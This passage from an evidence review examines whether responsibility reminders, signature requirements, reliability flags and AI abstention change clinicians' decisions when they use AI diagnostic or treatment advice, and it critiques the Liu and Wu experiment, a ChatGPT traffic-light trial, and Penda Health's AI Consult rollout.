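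The reply convincingly answers the claim that a reminder creates liability, but not the complaint that clinicians lack the means to meet their responsibility. Lawton and colleagues want developers to share liability with clinicians, and to tell them what a system is for, where it has been tested, which patients its training data left out and how it sets its thresholds. A clinician with that information could sometimes recognise when to doubt the advice.

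## Does a responsibility reminder change physicians' decisions?

Whatever its legal effect, a responsibility reminder helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions after reading it. Few researchers have tested this on clinicians who use AI. Liu and Wu's vignette study appears to be the only experiment that gave physicians different messages about responsibility and then scored their diagnoses. A plain reminder made no detectable difference, but diagnoses were much better after a message tied to disagreement with the AI. It is less clear that the mention of responsibility caused the improvement.

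### Four groups of physicians

Liu and Wu recruited licensed hospital physicians in China through an online research platform. Most were 40 or younger, about half had more than six years' experience, and 79% had used AI tools for at least six months. The ten cases came from the question bank for China's national medical licensing examination, and two clinical experts rated five as easy and five as difficult.

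The platform randomly assigned each physician to one of four groups. The control group saw no message about responsibility. The full-responsibility group read that the physician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved. This message is the closest to an ordinary reminder. The equal-responsibility group read that the physician and the AI system shared responsibility equally. The disagreement group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", got a prompt when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, asking them to check the information actively and take responsibility for the final decision.

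Each group had 24 physicians. In the table, accuracy is the average share of the ten cases that physicians got right in their final answers. A smaller calibration gap means that confidence was closer to accuracy.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – | 0.150 | – |
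| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 | 0.043 (−0.038 to 0.124) |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 | 0.233 (0.139 to 0.326) |
| Disagreement | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 | −0.110 (−0.179 to −0.040) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy. The interval is wide, though, so the true effect could be a gain or loss of nearly one case in ten. The physicians read this message before their first diagnosis, which is when Lerner and Tetlock would expect accountability to help. Yet the accuracy of the initial diagnoses, made before any AI advice, did not differ significantly between the groups.

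The disagreement group got more than one extra case in ten right. It also outperformed the full-responsibility group by 12 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = .003). Liu and Wu compared three groups with the control group on two main outcomes, which gives six chances of a false positive. The disagreement group's results would still be statistically significant after the usual correction for this.

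### What the calibration figures measure

In Liu and Wu's definition of the calibration gap, accuracy is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Taken literally, the definition gives a separate gap for every case. A physician with a confidence of 0.8 has a gap of 0.2 if the diagnosis is right and 0.8 if it is wrong.

The published figures can't be averages of such gaps. The disagreement group got about 28% of its diagnoses wrong, so the average gap could be 0.040 only if physicians were almost completely confident in their right diagnoses and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones. Physicians who could tell so precisely which diagnoses were wrong would presumably have changed them.

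The figures make more sense if Liu and Wu calculated one gap per physician, comparing the physician's average confidence over the ten cases with the share they got right. The study's trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), fits this explanation because it describes a calculation made after all the cases were complete.

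Even these gaps were probably not absolute. In the disagreement group, the average gap was 0.040 and the standard deviation, which measures how much physicians differed, was 0.084. Absolute gaps can't be negative, so if these were absolute, most physicians would have had almost no gap and a few would have had large ones. But with only ten cases per physician, chance alone would usually produce more than a tiny gap. A simpler explanation is that Liu and Wu averaged confidence minus accuracy, so some physicians' overconfidence partly cancelled others' underconfidence.

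If each group's gap is its average confidence minus its accuracy, then average confidence was 0.742 in the control group, 0.789 with full responsibility, 0.879 with equal responsibility and 0.757 in the disagreement group. The disagreement group was therefore about as confident as the control group, and its gap shrank because its physicians got more cases right. Its better calibration mostly reflects that gain in accuracy and is not a separate improvement.

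The equal-responsibility group's confidence was about 14 points higher than the control group's, but its accuracy was about 10 points lower. Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians left part of the thinking to the AI, but acknowledge that they didn't measure this. The physicians may also have felt surer because they agreed with the AI more often.

### What was different about the best group

Liu and Wu attribute the disagreement group's success to responsibility cues that appeared at the moment of conflict. But the groups differed in more than timing. The table combines descriptions of the groups from the article and Liu and Wu's trial protocol.

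| Ingredient | Full responsibility | Equal responsibility | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement before the first case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Message before the final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is responsible | The physician alone | The physician and the AI equally | The physician, with a cue at disagreements |
| Request to verify the information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
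| The AI's confidence level | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, according to the protocol |

Timing may be the smallest of these differences. In every group, physicians decided whether to revise their answer only when they disagreed with the AI. The full-responsibility group had its own message before final answers, so it would also have seen a reminder at that point. If both groups saw a message then, its content is a more likely reason for their different results than its timing.

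Unlike telling physicians that they are responsible, asking them to verify information gives them something to do. In the personnel-selection experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors with an instruction to check increased checking more clearly than a text about responsibility did. Here too, a message such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Check the findings again" might have worked just as well without mentioning responsibility.

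The AI's confidence level is an even bigger complication. If it varied from case to case, physicians in the disagreement group received information about the AI's reliability as well as a reminder. A physician who saw high confidence for one diagnosis and low confidence for another would have had a reason to accept the first and question the second. Liu and Wu mention the confidence level only in the protocol. In the article, they describe the allocation of responsibility as the only difference between the groups.

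The exact wording of the messages could help separate these explanations, but the protocol paraphrases them and the article's only supplement is a reporting checklist. A clearer test would show every physician a neutral notice of disagreement and separately vary whether it mentioned responsibility, whether it asked for verification and whether it gave the AI's confidence.

### Accepting good advice or catching bad advice

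Liu and Wu suggest that prompting physicians when they disagree with the AI could reduce automation bias. Physicians who resist wrong advice keep their original diagnoses, so if better resistance alone explained the result, the disagreement group would have made fewer revisions than the control group. Physicians in the disagreement group instead revised their diagnoses more often and agreed with the AI's reasoning more often.

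If the groups' initial diagnoses were equally accurate, the disagreement group gained 12.5 correct diagnoses per 100 over the control group by correcting more wrong diagnoses, abandoning fewer right ones, or both. If the whole gain came from abandoning fewer right ones, physicians in the disagreement group would have made 12.5 fewer revisions per 100 diagnoses than the control group. They could have made more revisions only if more than half of the gain came from extra corrections, or if they also replaced more wrong diagnoses with other wrong ones.

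Accuracy can even rise while resistance gets worse. In an invented example, physicians at first get 55 of 100 diagnoses right. The AI gives the right answer in 40 of the 45 cases they got wrong and a wrong answer in 5 of the 55 they got right.

| | Correct advice adopted | Right answers abandoned | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prompt | 5 of 40 | 1 of 5 | 59 |
| With a prompt | 20 of 40 | 3 of 5 | 72 |

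These totals are close to the actual totals in the control and disagreement groups. The prompt helps patients overall, but resistance to incorrect advice falls from 80% to 40%. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could do harm.

Something similar happened with a real system in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. Accuracy rose by about 12 points, although physicians gave up their own right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Readers can see this because the study separately reported how often physicians adopted correct advice and how often they resisted incorrect advice. Liu and Wu reported neither rate, nor how often GPT-5.2 was right.

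The data from the equal-responsibility group make it harder to attribute the whole result to physicians accepting more good advice. Physicians in that group also revised more often than the control group, and about as often as the disagreement group, but their final accuracy was 22 points below the disagreement group's. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. If GPT-5.2 had been right nearly every time, accepting more of its suggestions should have helped both groups.

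Perhaps GPT-5.2 was wrong fairly often, and the disagreement group was better at choosing which suggestions to accept. This would be the most favourable explanation for the prompt. However, a display of the AI's confidence could have helped physicians choose well without any effect of responsibility. The equal-responsibility group may also have started with less accurate diagnoses, since groups of 24 can differ considerably without the difference being statistically significant. Case-by-case results would help to distinguish between these explanations. Liu and Wu offer their data on request, although ISRCTN lists no plan to share data on individual participants.

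Physicians in the disagreement and equal-responsibility groups reported less mental effort and better collaboration with the AI than those in the other groups. This doesn't suggest more rigorous checking, since people who check more carefully would usually report more effort. The equal-responsibility group reported better collaboration even though it had the lowest accuracy, so clinicians' satisfaction is a poor way to choose between prompts.

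A prompt that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also can't correct errors they share. Physicians in the other groups couldn't revise a diagnosis that matched the AI's either, so the experiment can't show whether a general reminder would have led anyone to reconsider a shared error.

### A short session with small groups

With 24 physicians per group and the variation that Liu and Wu observed, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in accuracy of about 13 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would take roughly 160 physicians per group, so the study was likely to miss a modest benefit from the plain reminder. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only a large observed difference reaches statistical significance, so the true gain from the disagreement prompt could easily be smaller than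 12.5 points.

The whole session took about 10 minutes, according to ISRCTN. The instructions and final questionnaire took up some of that time, so physicians had at most about a minute for each case. They had little time to reconsider a case thoroughly and no patient to re-examine, which may have limited the benefit of feeling responsible. These constraints also make it less likely that the disagreement group improved by checking carefully.

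Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and then excluded nine who failed attention checks. Such exclusions are common in online research, but these probably removed some of the people most likely to click through a message without reading it. A hospital can't exclude such clinicians from its results. The four groups each ended up with 24 physicians, and such an even split would happen only about once in 900 tries under the simple randomization that Liu and Wu describe. The platform probably kept recruiting until each group had 24 usable participants, which would do little harm unless the messages affected who failed the checks.

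The physicians also knew which message they had received. Those asked to verify the advice could guess that the researchers wanted them to reconsider, and may have revised more for that reason. The analyst did not know which group was which, but this can't remove such an effect on the physicians' behaviour.

Liu and Wu filed a plan on AsPredicted, a website where researchers record their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They entered the study in ISRCTN, a clinical-trial registry, only in June 2026, months after the study had ended. In the article, they say they filed the plan before collecting data, but in the protocol they write "before formal analysis", which could mean later. The registry lists the first enrolment on 1 December 2025, before ethics approval on 27 December, which may be a clerical error. The journal's editor accepted the late registration because the risk of bias appeared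 low, but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully.

### Asking for a signature

A signature is a more formal reminder because it creates a record linking a named clinician to the decision. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested how people in Germany reacted to one. They described an imaginary hospital tool that estimated a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, within 48 hours. The 292 participants were 278 medical students, eight physicians and six nursing professionals.

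Each participant saw one of eight versions. The tool either explained its risk score or did not, and gave either detailed treatment advice or only a general call for prevention. In half of the versions, it also asked for a signature to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned preventive measures. Participants then answered questions on five-point scales about whether they trusted the tool and whether it threatened their professional identity, for example by reducing their control over clinical decisions.

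The signature had almost no effect on trust, with an estimated change of 0.024 points (95% confidence interval −0.173 to 0.222). It raised professional threat by an estimated 0.339 points (interval 0.110 to 0.569).

The second estimate, 0.339, applies to versions of the tool that did not explain the score, because the statistical model allowed the effect of a signature to depend on whether the tool gave an explanation. Across all versions, the simple correlation between the signature and perceived threat was 0.122, which corresponds to a difference of only about 0.17 points. The average threat score was 1.9 out of 5, so most participants did not feel very threatened with or without a signature.

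These results concern attitudes rather than decisions. Participants did not diagnose or treat patients, and the signature was hypothetical. A clinician who felt threatened might check the advice more carefully, avoid the tool or sign without reading, and the experiment can't show which. The participants were also students who had never signed for a treatment, so their responses are weak evidence of how experienced physicians would react.

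First reactions to a signature requirement may not last either. Ackerhans and colleagues cite research by Thomas and colleagues on electronic prescribing, in which mandatory signatures at first frustrated health professionals and made them prefer paper, but became less of an obstacle over time. This could reassure a hospital worried about resistance, though people may also stop objecting because signing has become automatic.

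### Physicians already feel responsible

Physicians may already have known what they read in the full-responsibility message. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice described responsibility for diagnosis and treatment as inseparable from the physician's role, with or without AI. In *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, researchers asked doctors in Singapore who should be liable if a patient got worse after a doctor followed an AI system's antibiotic recommendation. Twenty-two (73%) chose the doctor who made the final decision.

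But people can accept a responsibility in principle and feel it less strongly at a particular moment. Some of the German trainees acknowledged that AI recommendations could subtly influence their sense of responsibility. A reminder might still help them by bringing that responsibility back to mind. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible their physicians felt, so the message may not have changed that feeling, or may have changed it without improving their diagnoses.

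Other experiments address only parts of the question. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable in a flight simulation, while Tacconelli and colleagues measured how people judge a physician's choice after a patient is harmed. Some trials measured clinicians' decisions when they had to justify antibiotic prescriptions in writing, but those clinicians had no AI advice to judge.

An experiment without AI suggests that physicians change their decisions when they feel at risk of being sued. In *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, obstetrician-gynaecologists and orthopaedists watched videos of patients who were more or less critical of their doctors. When the physicians perceived a high liability risk, they chose defensive measures, such as medically unnecessary tests and surgery, 17 percentage points more often. Critical patients may also affect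 physicians in other ways, for instance by making it more uncomfortable to refuse them. Still, the increase is in the direction that McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts when missing a problem has worse consequences for the clinician.

A reminder strong enough to make physicians think about lawsuits could therefore change what they order without improving their diagnoses. The woman with the swollen calf, for example, might get a scan that the findings don't justify. The physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment could only name a diagnosis, so the experiment could not have detected extra scans, referrals or prescriptions.

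## Do flags help clinicians tell right AI advice from wrong?

A responsibility reminder is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so any benefit has to come from the clinician's own checking. A reliability flag can do more, because it gives the clinician new information about a particular piece of advice. It works if it leads clinicians to reject more incorrect advice without following less correct advice.

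A flag that only raises or lowers clinicians' trust in all AI advice doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong, although it could still improve their accuracy in a single experiment, depending on how often the AI was wrong.

### What physicians notice without a flag

Clinicians reject much bad advice without a flag, so a flag is useful only if it improves on that. In one experiment, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, the physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The recommended doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low, by design, for the other two. The physicians then said whether they would stop a machine that was about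 to give the recommended doses.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting those who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. Physicians therefore told unsafe recommendations from safe ones fairly well without a flag, though the errors were extreme. Because there were twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, about four in ten of the recommendations physicians would have stopped were safe.

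The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses. After an unsafe recommendation, their gaze settled on the AI's screen an average of 960 times, compared with 700 after a safe one. They did not look significantly more at the AI's explanation, or much more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and then studied the advice, although the patient's data might have shown them why it was wrong. For errors this large, a flag that only called the advice doubtful would have added little, but one that pointed to the relevant line of the chart might have helped more.

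In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop an unsafe recommendation, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, but a message in the AI's favour can evidently lead a physician to reverse a correct rejection.

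Flags should matter more when an error looks plausible. A wrong diagnosis with a fluent explanation is harder to spot than a tenfold overdose, and it is the kind of error LLMs tend to make.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the most direct test of a reliability flag on an LLM's diagnoses. The study took place in Pakistan with 72 physicians, who had all trained in using LLMs and practiced judging their output. Each was to work through six written cases in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. ChatGPT-5.1 had produced a recommendation for each case in advance, so that all physicians would see the same text regardless of their skill at prompting. They could consult the recommendations or ignore them. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

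The control group saw only the recommendations. Physicians in the treatment group also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind them that the model could be wrong. Below it, the recommendation had a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the software chose the colour by averaging three models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1.

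| Colour | Average confidence of the three models | Intended message |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Examine this advice critically |
| Orange | At or above its usual accuracy, but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | The models agree, but the standard warning still applies |

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and it suggests cellulitis for the woman with the swollen calf. If the three models rate that suggestion at 95%, 90% and 55%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If they rate it at 98%, 97% and 66%, the average is 87% and the light is orange, even though one rating is much lower than the others. An average can hide this kind of disagreement, which may be the most useful part of the signal.

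The light carried information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong, so it was more than a reminder to be careful. If the colours were accurate, a physician who trusted green and distrusted red could have outscored the control group without examining any case more closely. A higher score in the treatment group would show that the information was useful, but not that the physicians had reasoned better.

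The scoring rules appear in a copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2026). In each case, physicians earned one point for each of three plausible diagnoses and one for each correct finding for or against them. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned nine. Suitable next steps earned up to three more points. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the answers, and the researchers converted the points to a percentage.

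The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = .016). This gain is about half the 14.0-point loss from flawed advice that the same team measured in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The comparison is rough because the newer trial used a later version of ChatGPT and gave both groups flawed advice. The confidence interval also includes both a trivial benefit and a very large one.

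### Which cases produced the gain?

The trial's abstract reports a single difference between the groups and doesn't separate the results for flawed and sound advice. If that difference of 7.6 points is the average over all six cases, different patterns could have produced it. The table shows three hypothetical ones, and its last column applies the same effects to a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong.

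| Pattern | Change on flawed advice | Change on sound advice | Average with half the advice flawed | Average with a tenth flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians resist more bad advice and lose nothing | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Physicians become more suspicious of all advice | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| Physicians do better on every case | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

The trial's result would be the same in all three situations. In the second, the flag would do more harm than good if fewer than about one in five recommendations were wrong. ChatGPT's real error rate depends on the patients and the questions, but few hospitals would knowingly buy a system that was wrong half the time.

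According to the registry entry, the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the cues reduced acceptance of incorrect recommendations. If the 7.6 points refer only to the flawed cases, the effect on sound advice is unknown. The researchers also planned to compare the effect across colours. The most revealing cases would be any in which flawed advice got an orange or green light, because the flag would then have signalled that wrong advice could be trusted.

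Even separate scores would not measure true rates of adoption and resistance. Both rates require a diagnosis recorded before the advice appears, and the registry entry does not describe this step. A physician could have scored well on a flawed case by catching the error or by never opening the recommendation.

The planted errors may have made the light look better than it would in practice. ChatGPT did not make these errors by itself, so GPT-5.1 was rating flaws that someone else had introduced. It would probably be less critical of a mistake it had made unprompted. The other two models might make the same mistake if they were trained on similar material. The trial also tested the light on only six recommendations, because every physician saw the same ones.

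The researchers also tested the two cues together. The line about ChatGPT's accuracy was the same for every case, so it could only raise or lower physicians' trust overall, while the light could help them tell one case from another. A trial with four groups (no cue, the accuracy line, the light, and both) would separate the cues' effects. A fifth group with randomly coloured lights would show how much of the benefit came from accurate information and how much from having any signal at all.

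The trial is stronger than Liu and Wu's experiment on responsibility in one respect, because the researchers wrote their plan before they had data. The protocol for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is dated 26 December 2025, and the first physician enrolled on 17 January 2026. The researchers planned for 50 participants and ended with 72, and the abstract doesn't explain the change. Extra recruitment is a problem only if researchers decide on it after looking at the results. The team posted the results as a preprint on 2 June 2026, before peer review, and promised to release anonymised data when a journal publishes the article, which would let anyone compare the flawed and sound cases.

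### Highlighting a number that is already on the screen

An earlier experiment did separate right advice from wrong, but its alerts had almost no chance to work. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) used mock-ups of software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. For each X-ray, the software showed its conclusion and a confidence level from 50% (no better than a guess) to 100%. If it found pneumonia, it also showed a heat map of the areas that had influenced that conclusion.

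Four radiologists and four physicians from other specialties first saw four kinds of alert. One marked unusually high AI confidence, and another marked unusually low confidence. The third marked an X-ray unlike those in the training data, such as a child's, and the fourth marked a heat map that focused outside the lungs. Seven of the eight physicians wanted the high-confidence alert. The other alerts appealed mainly to the non-radiologists. All four non-radiologists wanted the alerts for low confidence and unusual X-rays, whereas the radiologists were divided about the low-confidence alert and only one wanted the alert for unusual X-rays.

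Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely on the AI more and so benefit more from learning when it is unreliable. Each group had only four people, so the evidence is weak. Non-radiologists may also be less able to act on a flag, as weaker chess players were in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment.

In the interviews, four physicians said they used the high-confidence alert as a reason to think again when they disagreed with the AI, and some said they would ask for another opinion or look up older images. One of these physicians also complained, "It's almost biasing me." The low-confidence alert mostly led people to disregard the AI's answer. One physician came to trust the AI more after an alert about a misplaced heat map, because the system had at least detected the problem. A warning about one answer can therefore make a system's other answers seem more trustworthy.

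Radensky and colleagues then tested the two confidence alerts on 33 other radiologists. Each rated 18 X-rays for signs of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, first alone and then with the AI's conclusion. They viewed nine X-rays in a version of the software with alerts and nine in a version without them. Both sets included one correct and one incorrect conclusion at high confidence, and one of each at low confidence. This design could have shown whether the alerts improved responses to wrong advice but worsened responses to right advice.

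The alerts made no significant difference in any of the four situations, but the radiologists needed little help. Before seeing the AI's conclusion, they were already right, on average, on seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence levels. The published test statistics imply that, in each situation, fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists changed their assessments by a different amount with the alert than without it.

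Both versions of the software also displayed the confidence level, and a radiologist who can see "51%" learns almost nothing from a coloured box that calls it low. The experiment therefore tested whether highlighting information helps, while the traffic-light trial tested whether providing it helps. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a flag is useful mostly for the information it adds to the screen.

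Radensky and colleagues also describe an experiment by Suresh and colleagues in which participants saw a model's probability for each possible answer. When the probabilities were low and close together, participants were less likely to follow incorrect recommendations, but they were no more accurate. Some may have rejected one wrong answer and chosen another.

### Advice for the hardest patients

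A reliability flag depends on recognising the cases in which the AI is weak. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. The study's model recommends a combination of fluids and vasopressors for the next four hours. Across all patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions.

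That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in at least five areas, such as kidney function and blood clotting, and among patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. But it held up among the most severely ill patients, as measured by a standard score. A case-risk alert based on severity would therefore have selected different patients than a reliability flag. It would have marked patients for whom the advice was about as good as usual and missed many for whom it was poor.

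Sivaraman and colleagues then gave complex written cases to American critical-care physicians, 228 of whom completed the experiment. Each physician chose among 14 to 16 treatments in four to six cases, one of them without the AI. Five experts had rated every treatment in advance, and a choice counted as optimal if it was rated highest for that case. The AI gave the physicians a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few to avoid. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often they would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the AI.

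| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. They had reason to expect the opposite, because less directive advice would force physicians to choose for themselves, which could protect them from the AI's mistakes. However, none of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without advice, so the apparent gain from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance (P = .077).

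Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, partly by adjusting it. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor, so they did not distinguish good advice from poor well when deciding whether to accept it outright. But when the advice was poor, they also seemed more likely to choose a treatment one step away from it (38.8%, compared with 25.5% without advice). For example, they might keep the recommended fluids but change the vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than distant ones.

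Adoption and resistance can't capture this behaviour because they only measure whether a clinician follows or rejects advice. That makes them better suited to diagnoses than to doses, which clinicians can adjust. The evidence for adjustment is also tentative. The increase in neighbouring choices was not statistically significant (P = .09), and with only six cases, the results depend heavily on whether the best treatment happened to be next to the AI's suggestion.

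The list of options to avoid worked as a kind of warning. When the list was poor, physicians chose a treatment on it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice, so they were avoiding treatments that the experts considered good. A reliability flag on correct advice could likewise turn clinicians away from good treatments.

Several physicians wrote that disagreement with the AI had made them think harder. One reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." This imagined observer resembles the audience in the accountability experiments, although only seven physicians made such comments.

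Sivaraman and colleagues propose that software could flag complex cases and present its advice on them differently. They did not test such a flag, and the physicians in the experiment got no hint that the AI was weaker on patients like these. The results give some reason to put the flag next to a single clear recommendation instead of replacing the recommendation with a list. However, the study used experts' ratings in place of real patient outcomes, and the typical physician spent less than two minutes on each case.

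### What people make of a missing flag

The break-even calculation for flags depends on how much less carefully clinicians check unflagged advice, which none of these experiments measured. The traffic-light trial gave every recommendation a colour instead of leaving some unmarked. Its green light explicitly reassured clinicians, which may be why the researchers used it only for unanimous certainty and kept the standard warning on the screen.

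The closest evidence comes from AI systems that sometimes give no advice. The advice they do give has passed a filter, much like unflagged advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 online participants to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

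One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group read that their AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, but it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Wolczynski and colleagues compared how often participants switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, where both groups received the same kind of advice.

| Participants | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained |
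|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups reacted differently, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = .016). The fall among the less confident participants was not statistically significant by itself. Average acceptance, weighted by group size, was about 64% with either AI, so the average alone would not have shown the effect.

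Acceptance did not rise among the less confident participants, as it should have if people generally took the remaining advice as guaranteed. Wolczynski and colleagues explain the rise among the self-rated experts differently. They argue that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling advice with their own judgment, and that they have less of this work to do when the AI sometimes gives no advice. The rise resembles the scarcity effect that Noti and Chen observed, where people who received less advice were more likely to follow it.

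The comparison group may also explain part of the gap. Every question had two equally good answers. Where the selective AI gave no advice, the comparison AI recommended one of these answers, even to participants who had already chosen the other. Confident people may have stopped listening after a few pointless corrections. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that unnecessary advice does harm than that withholding advice helps.

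A larger limitation for clinical use is that the AI's advice was always correct. Accepting it more often could therefore do no harm, and the experiment did not test whether participants would resist wrong advice. Physicians tend to be confident in their own field, so they might respond as the self-rated experts did. If so, a 15-point rise in acceptance would help them when the unflagged advice was right and hurt them when the filter had missed an error.

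Clinicians may also draw conclusions about a patient when the AI gives no advice. In the earlier study of selective prediction, they missed more true cases when they knew that the AI had withheld its answer, perhaps because they assumed there was nothing to find. The system had actually abstained because it was unsure. A short explanation such as "No advice: the system is uncertain about this patient" might prevent that misreading, but it would also be a reliability flag, with the same risk of reassuring clinicians about every case without one.

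In a fairly simple direct test, researchers would show two groups of clinicians the same wrong recommendation without a flag. One group would have seen flags on other cases, and the other would have seen none. The difference in how often the groups caught the error would be the effect of the missing flag. If flags reduced the share of unflagged errors caught from 30% to 15%, as in the invented break-even example, about 120 clinicians in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is roughly the number who took part in the sepsis experiment.

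## Do the effects hold in working clinics and over time?

The physicians in the traffic-light trial and in Liu and Wu's experiment made decisions about written cases in a single session. A clinician in a working clinic may see the same prompt several times an hour for months, while patients wait, and may stop reading it. Field studies can show whether that happens, but they are harder to interpret because clinics usually introduce training, coaching and software repairs along with the prompt.

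### Red alerts at Penda, before and after coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda Health gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. These 57 clinicians saw its green, yellow and red alerts, and had to acknowledge the red ones. For the other 49, the software stored its alerts without showing them.

Clinicians could acknowledge a red alert without changing anything, so Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. If a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic, for example, the model checked the record again and would probably return yellow or green. The left-in-red rate is more informative than acknowledgment because it reflects changes to the record. But it doesn't measure whether decisions were correct, since the same model raises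 the alert and determines whether the clinician has dealt with it.

The pop-ups had very little effect when the rollout began. Clinicians left 35–40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so poor advice was probably not the reason.

In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. High-performing clinicians at each clinic became "peer champions", who coached others and showed them how to use the tool. At training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also told clinicians with AI Consult their own left-in-red rates and which tenth of their peers they ranked in, and many were surprised by their position. Some had been writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the drugs, so Penda coached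 them to document during the visit.

The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The rate fell to zero among the most responsive tenth of clinicians, but the least responsive tenth got worse towards the end.

A panel of 108 physicians judged a sample of the visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found errors less often in the AI group's records than in the other group's, and the table shows the differences.

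| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction during active deployment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

### How much of the improvement came from the alerts?

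The second column measures the alerts and the coaching together, because the comparison group had neither. Korom and colleagues take the contrast between the columns as evidence that active deployment mattered. That is plausible, but chance could explain some or all of the change. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives P values for the difference between the two periods of about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors.

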